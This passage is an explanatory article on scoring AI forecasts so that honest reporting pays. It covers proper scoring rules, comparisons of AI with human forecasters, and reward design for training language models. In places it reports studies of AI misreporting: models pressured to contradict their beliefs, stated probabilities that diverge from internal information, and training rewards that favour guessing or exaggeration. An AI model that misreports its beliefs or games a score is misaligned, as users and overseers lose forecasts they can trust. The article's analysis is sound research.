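# Scoring AI-generated forecasts so that honest reporting is the best strategy

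## AI forecasters and what it means for one to report honestly

A probability forecast states how likely an event is, as a number between 0 and 1. Once the outcome is known, a scoring rule turns that number into points or money. Statisticians, economists and meteorologists have long studied which rules give forecasters a reason to state the probability they believe, because forecasters tend to report whatever the rule rewards. Most of that research was about human forecasters. Many forecasters are now AI systems, usually built on large language models (programs trained on very large amounts of text to continue a given text), and in 2026 the best of them roughly matched leading human forecasters in public comparisons.

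Metaculus, an online forecasting platform, runs tournaments for such systems, which it calls bots. One of its questions in early 2026 was whether Anthropic, an AI company, would be a designated supply chain risk on May 1, 2026. Suppose a bot believed the probability was 70% but reported 90%. Let p be the probability the forecaster believes and y be the probability it reports, so p = 0.7 and y = 0.9. Let x be the outcome, which is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. The answer to this question was yes, so x = 1. Let c be the consensus forecast, for example the median of everyone else's reports.

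### Honesty, accuracy and calibration

A report is honest if y = p. The bot in the example reported 90% when an honest report would have been 70%, and it scored higher because the answer was yes. Under the Brier reward, 1 − (y − x)², it earned 0.99 instead of 0.91. Had the answer been no, it would have earned 0.19 instead of 0.51. An observer can therefore learn almost nothing about honesty from a single resolved question.

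Accuracy is the closeness of y to x, normally over many questions. Calibration is agreement between stated probabilities and frequencies, so about 70% of the events a forecaster puts at 70% should happen. A forecaster can be well calibrated without being informative. According to *FutureEval spring results*, 33% of the yes-or-no questions in Metaculus's spring 2026 tournament resolved Yes. A bot that answered 0.33 every time would have been almost perfectly calibrated, but its forecasts would not have shown which questions were more likely to resolve Yes. Its average Brier reward would have been about 0.78, barely above the 0.75 for always answering 0.5.

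Neither honesty nor calibration guarantees the other. A forecaster that believes 93% and reports 93% is honest, but it is miscalibrated if it is right only 70% of the time. A forecaster that knows more than a well-calibrated crowd but reports the crowd's probability c instead of its own probability p will be calibrated but dishonest.

Meteorologists have long distinguished honesty from accuracy. In *What is a good forecast?*, Murphy (1993) distinguished consistency (the match between a forecaster's judgment and the forecast), quality (the match between forecast and observation), and value (the benefit to people who use the forecast to make decisions). Honesty is what Murphy called consistency, while accuracy and calibration are both aspects of quality. We can check quality by comparing forecasts with outcomes, but consistency is harder to check because the forecaster's judgment is internal.

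### What a language model's belief can be

For a person, p is a private judgment. Whether a language model has private judgments is disputed, but the theory of scoring needs only some quantity that accounts for both what the system reports and what it does. Smolin and Wilder (2026) tested for such a quantity in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*. They gave each model 16 prompts about each of 500 cases in three fields: screening patients for kidney disease, identifying the hidden werewolf in transcripts of a party game, and predicting the results of social science experiments. One prompt asked for a numerical probability, and the others asked for ratings, decisions or bets. They assumed that a single hidden number between 0 and 1 lay behind all 16 answers to a case, inferred it from some of the answers, and used it to predict the rest.

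This worked well with highly capable models. The predictions put pairs of cases in the right order roughly 80 to 95% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Just asking the best models for a probability gave over 90% of the predictive performance of the full set of prompts. Weak models did much worse on both measures.

The method takes the scale of the hidden number from the stated probabilities, so if a model overstated every probability in a regular way, its inferred "belief" would be overstated to match. The model's decisions are better evidence that y = p. A model told to act when the chance exceeds one third should start acting at a stated probability of about one third, whether the instruction gives that threshold directly, as an equivalent bet, or as equivalent penalties for the two kinds of error. GPT-5.6 Terra, the strongest of three models that Smolin and Wilder compared in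 this way, came close to doing so. Weaker models often acted only at a higher probability when the choice was a bet. However, none of the prompts gave a model any reason to misreport, so these results don't show whether a model would report honestly if it had one.

In the same experiments, about half the variation in two models' probabilities for a single case depended on which chain of reasoning the model had happened to write first. So it seems best to treat p as the belief of a model together with the text in its context, not of the model's fixed weights. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) points out that changing the prompt may change a model's belief, set off role-play, or induce it to mislead, and that an observer has difficulty telling which has happened. Some philosophers require more than prediction before they attribute belief. According to *Superficial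 Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making* (2026), Herrmann and Levinstein would attribute it only when conditions such as accuracy, coherence, uniformity and use are met, and never on the basis of one verbal report.

### Why an accurate system may still misreport

In *The MASK Benchmark*, Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) elicited models' beliefs and then pressured the models to contradict them. Larger models had more accurate beliefs but were no more honest.

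A model can also misreport without pressure or intent. In *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say*, Sarfati, Tiwari and colleagues (2026) studied Eternis-Forecaster 8B, a small language model trained for forecasting. The model gives an answer and a probability that the answer is right. Its answers were right 70% of the time when it gave a probability of 93%, and only 44% of the time when it gave 75%. The researchers fitted a probe, a small classifier that reads the model's internal activity, to predict whether each answer would prove correct. They compared the model's stated probabilities with the probe's by expected calibration error, which sorts forecasts into bins by probability and averages the gap in each bin between the probability and the frequency of success. The error was 0.093 for the model's stated probabilities and 0.044 for the probe's.

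The researchers fitted the probe to outcomes, so its output is a good measure of the information inside the model but not necessarily of anything the model acts on. Calling it the model's real belief therefore goes too far. The probe and the stated probabilities were about equally good at separating right answers from wrong ones, so much of the difference between them may lie in how the model converts its information into a number. In a related test on mathematics problems, with a model trained for calibration, rescaling the stated confidence gave a slightly lower calibration error than the probe did.

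People who build forecasting systems add their own adjustments to the model's forecasts. *AI forecasting in 2026*, a synthesis of Metaculus's analyses, found that 38% of the winning bots in its fall 2025 tournament capped their forecasts at a maximum and minimum. Among the winners, capping was associated with higher scores, probably because one near-certain forecast that turns out wrong can wipe out a season's gains. If the underlying model assigns a probability of 99% and the surrounding code publishes 95%, the report departs from the model's p. A builder could defend 95% as the honest figure for the system as a whole, because the model sometimes misreads the question. That defence seems right if the cap reflects how often such errors occur, but it is weak if the cap's only purpose is to limit losses.

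### Incentives, equilibrium and the three routes by which a score acts

A scheme is incentive compatible if honest reporting is a best strategy for each participant, meaning that no other report has a higher expected reward, whatever p is. A proper scoring rule has this property for a forecaster on its own. The definition allows other reports to do as well as the honest one. If a scheme awards one point whenever y falls on the correct side of 0.5, a forecaster with p = 0.7 expects 0.7 points from reporting 0.70, but also from any other report above 0.5, such as 0.51 or 0.99.

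When a forecaster's reward also depends on what others report, its best strategy depends on their strategies. An equilibrium is a set of strategies, one for each participant, in which no participant can gain by changing only their own. Suppose two forecasters each receive a dollar if their reports match. It is an equilibrium for both forecasters to always report 0.5, since either would lose the dollar by deviating alone, but their reports then contain no information. A proof that honesty is an equilibrium therefore doesn't show that participants will be honest, because they may end up in a different equilibrium.

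These definitions assume that a forecaster responds to its score. The score can affect an AI system's forecasts as a reward in training, as a basis on which people choose one system over another, or as a goal the system pursues while it answers. For example, a flawed scheme might give a forecaster with p = 0.7 a higher average score for reporting 0.9 than for reporting 0.7. Training on that score would reinforce whatever produced higher rewards, so the reported probabilities would drift upward even if nothing in the system represented the scheme. Selection would not change any individual system, but a developer comparing ten of them would keep one that happened to overstate its probabilities. A system that pursued the score as a goal would work out that 0.9 scores higher on average and report 0.9.

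Training on scores is already common. In reinforcement learning from verifiable rewards, a program checks each of the model's answers, and training makes rewarded behavior more likely. The reward is usually 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise. As Sarfati and colleagues note, this treats a confident error and a cautious guess alike, so calibration can get worse while accuracy improves. One remedy adds a Brier term for the model's stated confidence to the reward. Training can change the model's belief p as well as its report y, and a rise in the score does not show which of them changed. Paying a human forecaster mostly avoids this complication.

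Metaculus selects the team of bots that faces its professional forecasters by ranking bots on their total score on a separate set of questions and taking the top ten. Builders also select among models and prompts, which favors whatever their chosen measure rewards. *AI forecasting in 2026* describes a prompt that Metaculus had optimized for closeness to the platform's community prediction, in effect for y near c. It beat the ordinary prompt on that measure, but in a live tournament it averaged 2.76 points per question against the ordinary prompt's 4.71. Metaculus lists several possible explanations for this result, all untested.

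A system can treat the score as a goal only if it has some idea of what earns a reward. Metaculus's standard prompt opens with "You are a professional forecaster interviewing for a job", which gives the system a motive of sorts, but the prompt contains no scoring formula. Smolin and Wilder's betting prompts did state payoffs, and the strongest model acted on them roughly as a calculating agent would. This is evidence that capable models can follow a payoff stated in a prompt, but it doesn't show whether they pursue scores unasked.

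The mathematical results mostly describe an agent that pursues the score as a goal, knowing the scoring scheme and maximizing its expected reward. Applying them to training requires assuming that training finds the behavior with the highest expected reward, and applying them to selection requires assuming there are enough questions for skill to outweigh luck.

### How AI forecasters compare with people in late 2026

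Metaculus has compared its bot team with a team of ten professionals, its Pro Forecasters, in six seasons. On a question that resolves Yes, the bot team's score is 100 × ln(bot team's probability ÷ Pro team's probability). Zero means equal performance and a negative score means the Pros did better. If the Pros gave the actual outcome 70%, a score of −20 corresponds to about 57% from the bots. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, gives the whole series of average scores:

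| Season | Bot team's score | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Q3 2024 | −11.3 | 0.036 |
| Q4 2024 | −8.9 | 0.079 |
| Q1 2025 | −17.7 | 0.001 |
| Q2 2025 | −20.03 | 0.00001 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | 0.247 (one-sided) |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | 0.935 (two-sided) |

The summer p-value means that if the two teams were equally good, chance alone would produce a gap at least this large, in either direction, about 93.5% of the time. This does not prove that the teams are equally good. In the spring, with 99 shared questions, the 95% confidence interval ran from −4.87 to 2.37, which is consistent with a modest lead for either side. The change from spring to summer is not significant either (p = 0.784). The large change came between mid-2025 and early 2026. Individual Pros still do well, and in the summer four of the ten beat every bot.

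ForecastBench, a benchmark run by the Forecasting Research Institute, compares AI systems with superforecasters, people with outstanding records in earlier forecasting tournaments. In October 2025, the institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?* reported a Brier score of 0.101 for the best model and 0.081 for superforecasters (here the score is the squared error itself, so lower is better) and projected parity for late 2026. In July 2026, earlier than projected, its *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. For the top system, from the company Cassi AI, a one-sided test of equal accuracy gave a p-value of 0.41. That system was also the first AI to rank above the superforecaster median on questions from prediction markets and forecasting platforms.

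The institute last collected superforecasters' predictions for that comparison in 2024 and now extrapolates from them, which it says becomes less reliable over time. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects to measuring improving AI systems against a fixed human baseline. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' work and so has a stake in the answer, but the objection is sound. It doesn't apply to the Metaculus comparison, which uses new human forecasts every season and has much the same result.

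The parity between AI and human forecasters applies to ordinary questions that will resolve soon. Alexander (2026) reports in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that specialists still rate AI below top superforecasters on conditional questions (if one thing happens, how likely is another?). Both human and AI forecasters have repeatedly underestimated progress in AI.

### Why honesty matters more as people rely on the forecasts

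Bright Line Watch, a group of political scientists who monitor American democracy, now publishes forecasts from three AI companies beside those of its experts (*July 2026 AI forecasts and rationales*, 2026). Alexander expects automated forecasts to inform AI policy and grantmaking if they become good enough at predicting AI itself. In *Tetlock Among the Machines*, de Neufville (2026), who works with the forecasting company Preseen, sees the main use in letting decision makers explore many alternatives in detail, since panels of human forecasters are usually too slow and expensive for that.

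Honest reporting matters even when a system has a good track record, because users can correct its forecasts only if the distortion is regular and they have enough resolved questions similar to the new one. Metaculus made a similar correction with a standard rescaling method, which improved its bots' Brier scores by 0.016 on yes-or-no questions. But many of the questions decision makers care about concern policies nobody will adopt or dates decades away, so users won't have similar resolved questions to work from. The correction would also miss a distortion that depends on who is asking, or on what the answer might lead them to do.

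Readers used to be able to check a bot's report against human forecasts as well. When bots were clearly worse than the crowd, a reader who saw a report y far from the crowd's forecast c could reasonably side with c. Metaculus now finds that the community prediction is starting to provide little signal to the best bots. When one of these bots departs from the consensus, it is getting harder for a reader to tell whether the bot has information the crowd lacks or is misreporting.

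## How a proper scoring rule makes honesty optimal

Scoring a probability by its distance from the outcome rewards exaggeration. Under the reward 1 − |y − x|, the forecaster earns the probability it gave to the actual outcome, so a report of 0.7 earns 0.7 if the event happens and 0.3 if it doesn't. A forecaster that believes 0.7 and reports 0.7 expects 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.58. If it reports 1 instead, it earns 1 with probability 0.7 and nothing otherwise, so it expects 0.70.

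The problem is not specific to 0.7. For any belief p, the expected reward is

py + (1 − p)(1 − y) = (1 − p) + (2p − 1)y

Plotted against y, this is a straight line. It slopes upward if p is above 0.5, so the best report is 1, and downward if p is below 0.5, so the best report is 0. At p = 0.5, every report does equally well. Anyone reading the reports would learn only which outcome the forecaster thought more likely. The rule also fails when there are more than two outcomes. In *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology*, Neyman (2024) imagines a forecaster who gives tomorrow a 70% chance of sun, 20% of cloud and 10% of rain. Her expected score is 0.54 if she reports those numbers and 0.70 if she reports that sun is certain.

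### The Brier reward

Squaring the error makes honest reporting optimal. Under the Brier reward, 1 − (y − x)², a forecaster that believes an event has a probability of 0.7 has an expected reward of 0.79 if it reports 0.7, 0.78 if it reports 0.8, and 0.70 if it reports 1. Raising its report from 0.7 to 1 gains it 0.09 if the event happens, because its error falls from 0.3 to 0, but loses it 0.51 if the event doesn't happen, because its error grows from 0.7 to 1. The loss is less than half as likely as the gain but more than five times as large, so the change lowers the expected reward.

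The general result takes one line of algebra. The error is 1 − y with probability p and y with probability 1 − p, so the expected squared error is

p(1 − y)² + (1 − p)y² = y² − 2py + p = (y − p)² + p(1 − p)

The term p(1 − p) comes from the forecaster's uncertainty about the event, and the report does not affect it. The term (y − p)² is zero if the report is honest and positive otherwise. Misreporting therefore increases the expected penalty by exactly (y − p)², whether the forecaster overstates or understates its belief.

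Brier, a meteorologist at the US Weather Bureau, wanted a score that would not lead forecasters into "hedging" or "playing the system". He observed in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability* (1950) that a forecaster often finds it easier to work out how different forecasts would affect the score than to analyze the weather. His original score adds up the squared errors for every possible outcome. On a yes-or-no question it equals 2(y − x)², which runs from 0 for a perfect forecast to 2 for the worst one. In his example, it rained on three of ten occasions, and the actual forecasts scored 0.19. A forecaster with no skill who said 30% every time would have scored 0.42, and one who said 20% every time, 0.44. The 30% forecast scores better by the same algebra, with p as the observed frequency of rain instead of the forecaster's belief.

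If p is the forecaster's belief, (y − p)² is therefore the expected reward it loses by lying. If p is the true probability and the forecaster honestly reports a mistaken belief y, (y − p)² is the expected reward it loses through the mistake. Neyman also interprets the formula as the value of information. A forecaster that starts at 0.5 and then learns something that moves it to 0.7 expects to gain 0.04 by updating its report, so the Brier reward also gives it a reason to investigate. The computer scientist John McCarthy considered both incentives in a 1956 paper on paying a weatherman. In a later letter, McCarthy (1981) recalled that he wanted the weatherman to state his actual probabilities and to carry out the experiments the client would have chosen if the client had been paying for them. His solution amounted to selling the weatherman the client's business and adding a fair side bet on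 the weather.

### The log and spherical scores

The statistician I. J. Good proposed the log score in 1952. The forecaster earns ln y if the event happens and ln(1 − y) if it doesn't. Both numbers are zero or negative, and higher is better. A forecaster with belief p expects

p ln y + (1 − p) ln(1 − y)

The slope of this expression with respect to y is p/y − (1 − p)/(1 − y), which is positive when y is below p, zero at y = p, and negative above it. So reporting p is again the unique best choice. With p = 0.7, the forecaster's expected score is −0.611 if it reports 0.7, −0.765 if it reports 0.9 and −1.389 if it reports 0.99. If it reports 1, its expected score is minus infinity, because the outcome it gave zero probability has a 30% chance of happening. Developers already use this score with its sign reversed as the training loss for language models, as Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues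 (2023) note in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*.

The less familiar spherical score gives the forecaster y ÷ √(y² + (1 − y)²) if the event happens, and (1 − y) divided by the same square root if it doesn't. A drawing shows why this is proper. The report is an arrow from the origin to (y, 1 − y), and the belief is an arrow from the origin to (p, 1 − p). Dividing by the square root gives the report arrow a length of 1, so only its direction affects the score. The expected score is the length of the belief arrow times the cosine of the angle between the two arrows. It is highest when they point the same way, which happens only at y = p. With p = 0.7, the forecaster's expected score is 0.762 for reporting 0.7, 0.729 for 0.9 and 0.700 for 1.

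The biggest practical difference between the three scores is the penalty for a confident error. Bickel (2007), in *Some Comparisons among Quadratic, Spherical, and Logarithmic Scoring Rules*, puts them on a common scale, on which certainty in the correct answer earns 1 and a report of 0.5 earns 0. (Multiplying a proper score by a positive number, or adding a constant, doesn't change which report is best.) On that scale, a forecaster earns the following when the event does not happen:

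| Report | Brier | Log | Spherical |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | −0.96 | −0.74 | −1.07 |
| 0.9 | −2.24 | −2.32 | −2.04 |
| 0.99 | −2.92 | −5.64 | −2.38 |
| 0.999 | −2.99 | −8.97 | −2.41 |
| 1 | −3 | −∞ | −2.41 |

Up to about 0.9, the scores are similar. Beyond that, the Brier and spherical penalties level off while the log penalty keeps growing. Neyman recommends the log score when the person asking for the forecast cares about the difference between very low and extremely low probabilities. The economist Reinhard Selten objected to the same property, because a forecaster that once gives zero probability to something that happens gets an infinite penalty, which no later forecasts can offset.

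The log score also depends only on the probability given to the actual outcome. Every score has this property when there are two outcomes, because one probability determines the other. With three or more, no other kind of proper score has it, and the alternatives can produce results that look unfair. Suppose one forecaster gives three possible outcomes 50%, 50% and 0%, another gives them 48%, 26% and 26%, and the first outcome occurs. Their total squared errors are 0.50 and about 0.41. The second forecaster gets the better Brier score, despite giving the correct answer a lower probability, because it spread the rest more evenly. Bickel points out that students taking an exam would probably see this as unfair.

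### Why there are infinitely many proper rules

A single construction produces all three of these scoring rules. On a yes-or-no question, a scoring rule assigns each report two possible scores, one for each outcome. Under the Brier reward, a report of 0.9 scores 0.99 if the event happens and 0.19 if it doesn't. The expected score for that report, plotted against the forecaster's belief p, is a straight line from 0.19 at p = 0 to 0.99 at p = 1. Every other report has its own line, and the forecaster does best by choosing the report whose line is highest at its own p.

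Let G(p) be the expected reward of an honest forecaster with belief p. For the Brier reward, G(p) = 1 − p(1 − p), a U-shaped curve with a height of 1 at both ends and 0.75 in the middle. The line for a report of 0.9 touches this curve at p = 0.9 and lies below it everywhere else. At p = 0.7, the line is at 0.75 and the curve is at 0.79. A forecaster that believes 0.7 therefore loses 0.04 in expected reward by reporting 0.9. This loss equals (0.9 − 0.7)², the squared difference between the report and the belief.

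If a rule is strictly proper, this must be true for every report, because a forecaster with any other belief has to do better by reporting honestly. A curve that lies above such a line at every point is strictly convex, meaning that it bends upward throughout. The argument also works in reverse. Draw any smooth, strictly convex curve G between 0 and 1. When a forecaster reports y, draw the tangent to the curve at y. Pay the forecaster the height of the tangent at 1 if the event happens, and its height at 0 if it doesn't:

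S(y, 1) = G(y) + (1 − y)G′(y)

S(y, 0) = G(y) − yG′(y)

Here S(y, x) is the payment and G′(y) is the slope of the curve at y. The tangents to a strictly convex curve lie below it except where they touch, so honesty is the only best report. Apart from some technical conditions about infinite scores, a rule is strictly proper if and only if it comes from a strictly convex curve in this way. (At a corner, any line that touches the curve without crossing it will serve as the tangent.)

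According to *Proper scoring rules for estimation* (2025), McCarthy's 1956 paper characterized the proper rules for any finite number of outcomes. Leonard Savage developed the idea in 1971. McCarthy's letter mentions an error that affected the case of just two kinds of weather, which he had never gone back to. *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation* (Gneiting and Raftery, 2005; journal version 2007) gave a rigorous and more general proof that covers yes-or-no questions.

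There are infinitely many strictly proper rules because there are infinitely many convex curves. With G(y) = y³, an arbitrary choice, the formulas give a payment of 3y² − 2y³ if the event happens and −2y³ if it doesn't. A forecaster that believes 0.7 expects 0.343 from reporting 0.7, 0.324 from reporting 0.6, and 0.320 from reporting 0.8. Honest reporting again has the highest expected payment, although overstating now reduces it slightly more than understating does. Savage showed that only under the Brier score and its rescaled versions does the expected loss from misreporting stay the same when the belief and the report are swapped.

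The picture also shows how rules fail. Under 1 − |y − x|, the honest forecaster's expected reward is p² + (1 − p)², also a convex curve. But the line for each report is only half as steep as the tangent, so it cuts through the curve. At p = 0.7, the line for a report of 1 is above the curve, with an expected reward of 0.70 against 0.58 for the honest report. A rule that gives one point for being on the correct side of 0.5 doesn't favor the honest report over others on the same side, because its curve is a V and all reports on the same side share a line.

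### How little a small lie costs

The expected loss (y − p)² shrinks quickly as the report y approaches the belief p. Under the Brier reward, a forecaster that believes the probability is 0.70 loses 0.09 on average by reporting 1 and 0.01 by reporting 0.80, but only 0.0025 by reporting 0.75. If it were paid $1,000 times the Brier reward, it would expect $790.00 from reporting 0.70 and $787.50 from reporting 0.75. Larger payments would increase this difference in dollars but not as a share of the total.

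A penalty this small is also hard to detect in results. If the forecaster's belief is accurate, the event happens 70% of the time, and whenever it does, reporting 0.75 scores better than reporting 0.70 would have. The forecaster falls behind on average only because it loses more when the event doesn't happen than it gains when it does. It would take more than 1,300 independent questions like this one for the expected loss to reach twice its standard error. Metaculus's comparison of bots with professionals in spring 2026 used 99 questions.

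Small lies do little harm to the people who use the forecast. Suppose each of them acts if the reported probability is above some threshold, which depends on how bad a false alarm is compared with missing the event. If the forecaster believes 0.70 and reports 0.75, it misleads only the people whose thresholds are between those numbers, and for them the decision was nearly a toss-up. A lie half as large would mislead half as many people and do each of them half as much harm on average, so the total harm grows with the square of the lie's size.

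Gneiting and Raftery restate a theorem, proved by Schervish in 1989, that under mild conditions every proper rule for yes-or-no questions is a weighted sum of losses of this kind over all thresholds, with weights that depend on the rule. The Brier score weights all thresholds equally. The log score gives more weight to thresholds near 0 and 1, so it penalizes the same size of misstatement more heavily there. Overstating 0.99 as 0.999 carries an expected penalty of about 0.014 under the log score, more than 80 times the penalty for overstating 0.5 as 0.509. Under the Brier score, the expected penalty is 0.00008 in both cases.

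The designer of a score can therefore choose where it penalizes lies most, but concentrating the penalty in one place leaves little of it elsewhere. In *Choosing a strictly proper scoring rule*, Merkle and Steyvers describe a strictly proper rule with nearly all of its weight on thresholds around 0.25. It would give practically equal scores to someone who always reported 0.85 and someone who always reported 0.5. They call such a rule "practically non-strict". So a proof that a rule is strictly proper shows that the rule penalizes lying, but the penalty may be far too small to influence a real forecaster.

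### Choosing a rule changes who comes out ahead

Proper rules agree that the honest report is best, but they don't have to agree on the order of the others. Imagine a long series of events that each have a true probability of 0.7. One forecaster believes and reports 0.9 every time, and another believes and reports 0.51. Their expected scores, with a perfectly informed forecaster for comparison, are:

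| Report | Brier reward | Log score | Spherical score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 0.790 | −0.611 | 0.762 |
| 0.9 | 0.750 | −0.765 | 0.729 |
| 0.51 | 0.754 | −0.685 | 0.713 |

The forecaster that reports 0.51 wins under the Brier and log scores but loses under the spherical score. Both forecasters are honest, and both would worsen their expected scores by changing their reports, so neither result is a mistake in the scoring.

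Machete proved the general pattern behind this reversal in *Contrasting Probabilistic Scoring Rules* (2011). If two forecasts miss the true probability by equal amounts in opposite directions, they get the same expected Brier score, but the log score favors the more cautious forecast and the spherical score favors the more confident one. In the example, the misses are 0.20 and 0.19, so the Brier scores are nearly tied, and the spherical score favors confidence by enough to reverse the order. This can happen only in averages, because on a single yes-or-no question, as Bickel notes, all three scores rank first whoever gave the actual outcome the higher probability.

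How much this matters in practice seems to depend on the forecasters. Bickel examined five years of a Stanford exam in which 1,030 students assigned probabilities to multiple-choice answers. The three scores ranked the students' total results almost identically, with rank correlations of at least 0.991 (1 means identical rankings). Merkle and Steyvers compared ten people who all forecast the same 21 world events, and found a correlation of only 0.15 between the Brier and log rankings. One person who tended to give extreme probabilities came third under the Brier score and last under the log score. With only ten people, the 0.15 figure is not a reliable guide to other groups. But the Stanford rankings may have agreed unusually closely, because the exam used the log score and the students had good reason to avoid extreme answers.

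*Beyond Strictly Proper Scoring Rules* (2020) argues from similar reversals that being strictly proper is not enough when comparing imperfect forecasters, and recommends always including the log score. That is reasonable if near-certain errors hurt users most. If users mainly make decisions at moderate probabilities, one near-certain error can outweigh a long record of useful forecasts under the log score. Whoever runs the comparison should choose the rule before seeing the forecasts, because afterward they could pick a rule that favors a particular forecaster.

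### What the theorem assumes

The conclusion that a forecaster does best by reporting y = p depends on five assumptions:

- The score is all the forecaster wants, so it gains nothing else by reporting one number instead of another.
- The forecaster maximizes its expected score, and not, for example, its chance of getting the highest score.
- Whoever pays the reward eventually observes the outcome.
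- The report does not affect the outcome.
- Forecasters act separately, each choosing its report to raise its own score and not a shared total.

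## Training language models on forecast scores

When a developer trains a language model on forecast scores, a program adjusts the model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine its output, to make forecasts like the high-scoring ones more likely. Whether this produces honest reports depends on the score and on how the program changes it before adjusting the weights. The simplest case uses a proper score computed from real outcomes, though developers could instead train on readers' approval or on agreement with other forecasters.

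### From a resolved question to a change in the model

Most recent work uses group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a method that the AI company DeepSeek introduced in 2024 for training models on mathematics. Applied to forecasting, it has four steps:

1. Take a question whose answer is already known, and show the model only information from before some cutoff date, when the answer was still open.
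2. Sample several responses, typically between 4 and 32. Each contains some written reasoning and then a probability. They differ because the model chooses its words partly at random.
3. Score each probability against the outcome, and subtract the group's average score. The difference is called the advantage.
4. Adjust the weights so that responses with a positive advantage become more likely and responses with a negative one become less likely, in proportion to its size.

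Suppose a model gives four forecasts of 0.5, 0.6, 0.7 and 0.9 for an event, and that 70% of events like this one happen. Under the Brier reward, the advantages are:

| Forecast | If the event happens | If it doesn't | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | −0.1225 | 0.2275 | −0.0175 |
| 0.6 | −0.0325 | 0.1175 | 0.0125 |
| 0.7 | 0.0375 | −0.0125 | 0.0225 |
| 0.9 | 0.1175 | −0.3325 | −0.0175 |

If the event happens, training on this one question pushes the model hardest toward 0.9. Training favors 0.7 only on average, over many similar questions. Subtracting the group's average score keeps high scores on easy questions from being mistaken for good forecasting. It does no harm, because it lowers every forecast's score by the same amount.

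The method therefore needs a lot of resolved questions. Turtel, Franklin and colleagues (2025), in *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future*, started with 10,000 from the prediction market Polymarket. They used each question only once, in date order, because on a second pass the model began to learn how events had turned out instead of how to predict them. *FutureWorld* (2026) instead trains its model only on questions that are still open, and gives the Brier reward once they resolve. The model's accuracy generally rose over eight days of training.

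Small models can gain a lot from training on forecast scores. In *Do Your Own Research*, Afifi, Kiulian and colleagues (2026) trained one that searches the web for its own evidence. Its average squared error was 0.254, against 0.256 for Anthropic's much larger Claude Opus 4.5, and it cost about 5% as much to run. Neither result is impressive, since always answering 0.5 gives an error of 0.25 on yes-or-no questions.

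### Why rewarding only right answers teaches guessing

The usual reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for anything else encourages guessing. If a model's best guess at someone's birthday has a 20% chance of being right, guessing earns 0.2 on average, while "I don't know" earns 0. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) prove that declining to answer is never the best response under this kind of grading, whatever the model believes. They also found that nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined gave no credit for admitting uncertainty. Developers compare models on such benchmarks, so choosing the models that score best also favors guessing.

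Their remedy is to state a confidence threshold t in the question. A right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer loses t/(1 − t) points. A model whose answer has a probability p of being right then expects

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

which is positive only if p is greater than t. With t = 0.75 the penalty is 3 points (the 2025 paper lists it as 2, apparently a slip). An answer with a 60% chance of being right has an expected score of −0.6, so the model should decline, while an answer with an 80% chance has an expected score of 0.2. Kalai and colleagues want the threshold stated openly because otherwise no single model can be best: a cautious one wins if errors are costly and a bold one wins if they are cheap.

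Caution can make a model less useful. InfoQ (2025) reported OpenAI's error rates of 26% for GPT-5-thinking-mini and 75% for the older o4-mini. It also reported one commenter's objection that the newer model must be answering "I don't know" more than half the time, and that nobody would use such a model.

### Adding a Brier term to the reward

A threshold reveals only whether p is above or below t, and a forecast has to give the number itself. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, had models give an answer and then a confidence. Their reward is

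x − (y − x)²

where x is 1 if the answer is correct and 0 if not, and y is the stated confidence. A right answer at a confidence of 0.8 earns 0.96, and a wrong one at the same confidence earns −0.64.

Damani and colleagues' reward is closely related to the threshold scheme. Multiplying Kalai and colleagues' points by 1 − t means that a right answer earns 1 − t and a wrong one loses t. If the model answers whenever t is below y, its average score over all thresholds from 0 to 1 is then exactly half of Damani and colleagues' reward.

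The extra point for a correct answer is necessary because the model chooses the answer that its confidence refers to. With the Brier penalty alone, it could give an absurd answer, state a confidence of 0, and score perfectly every time. With the extra point, an honest model's expected score is p − p(1 − p) = p², where p is the probability that its answer is right, so it does best by choosing the answer most likely to be right and stating p as its confidence. One point is not enough with the log score, because an honest model's expected score would be −0.19 for an answer with a 50% chance of being right and 0 for an answer certain to be wrong. Damani and colleagues show that no finite bonus is large enough, because the log score's penalties have no limit. In ordinary yes-or-no forecasting, the question fixes the event, so a proper score is enough by itself.

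The experiment used Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, and 20,000 training questions that require combining facts from different paragraphs. Two thirds of the questions were missing one or both of the paragraphs needed to answer them. After training with the right-or-wrong reward, the model got 63.0% of test questions right, with an expected calibration error of 0.37. That error matches the 37% of answers it got wrong, so it must have given almost every answer a confidence near 100%. With the Brier term added to the reward, accuracy was 62.1% and the calibration error was 0.03. The reward affected calibration more than the instructions did, since telling the first model to reason about its uncertainty only lowered its calibration error to 0.34.

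The improvement carried over only partly to six other sets of questions, where the average calibration error was 0.21 with the Brier term and 0.46 without it. An error of 0.21 is still large, and the model sometimes gave high confidence to several answers that couldn't all be right. A separate classifier that predicted when the first model was right did almost as well, with an error of 0.24.

### How one division undoes a proper score

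Standard GRPO also has a step not listed above. After subtracting the group's average reward, it divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards, which keeps the adjustments similar in size across questions. According to *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026), when rewards are right-or-wrong, this division shifts training effort toward very easy and very hard questions, but the best policy is still to answer everything correctly. When the model forecasts probabilities, however, the division changes which report is best.

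Suppose a model makes two forecasts, 0.7 and 0.9, for an event that happens 70% of the time. The Brier reward for 0.9 is 0.08 higher than for 0.7 if the event happens and 0.32 lower if it doesn't, so 0.7 has the higher average reward. Dividing by the standard deviation makes the two gaps equal, so the forecast with the higher reward always gets an advantage of +1 and the other gets −1. The forecast of 0.9 now has an average advantage of 0.7 − 0.3 = +0.4, and the honest forecast of 0.7 has −0.4.

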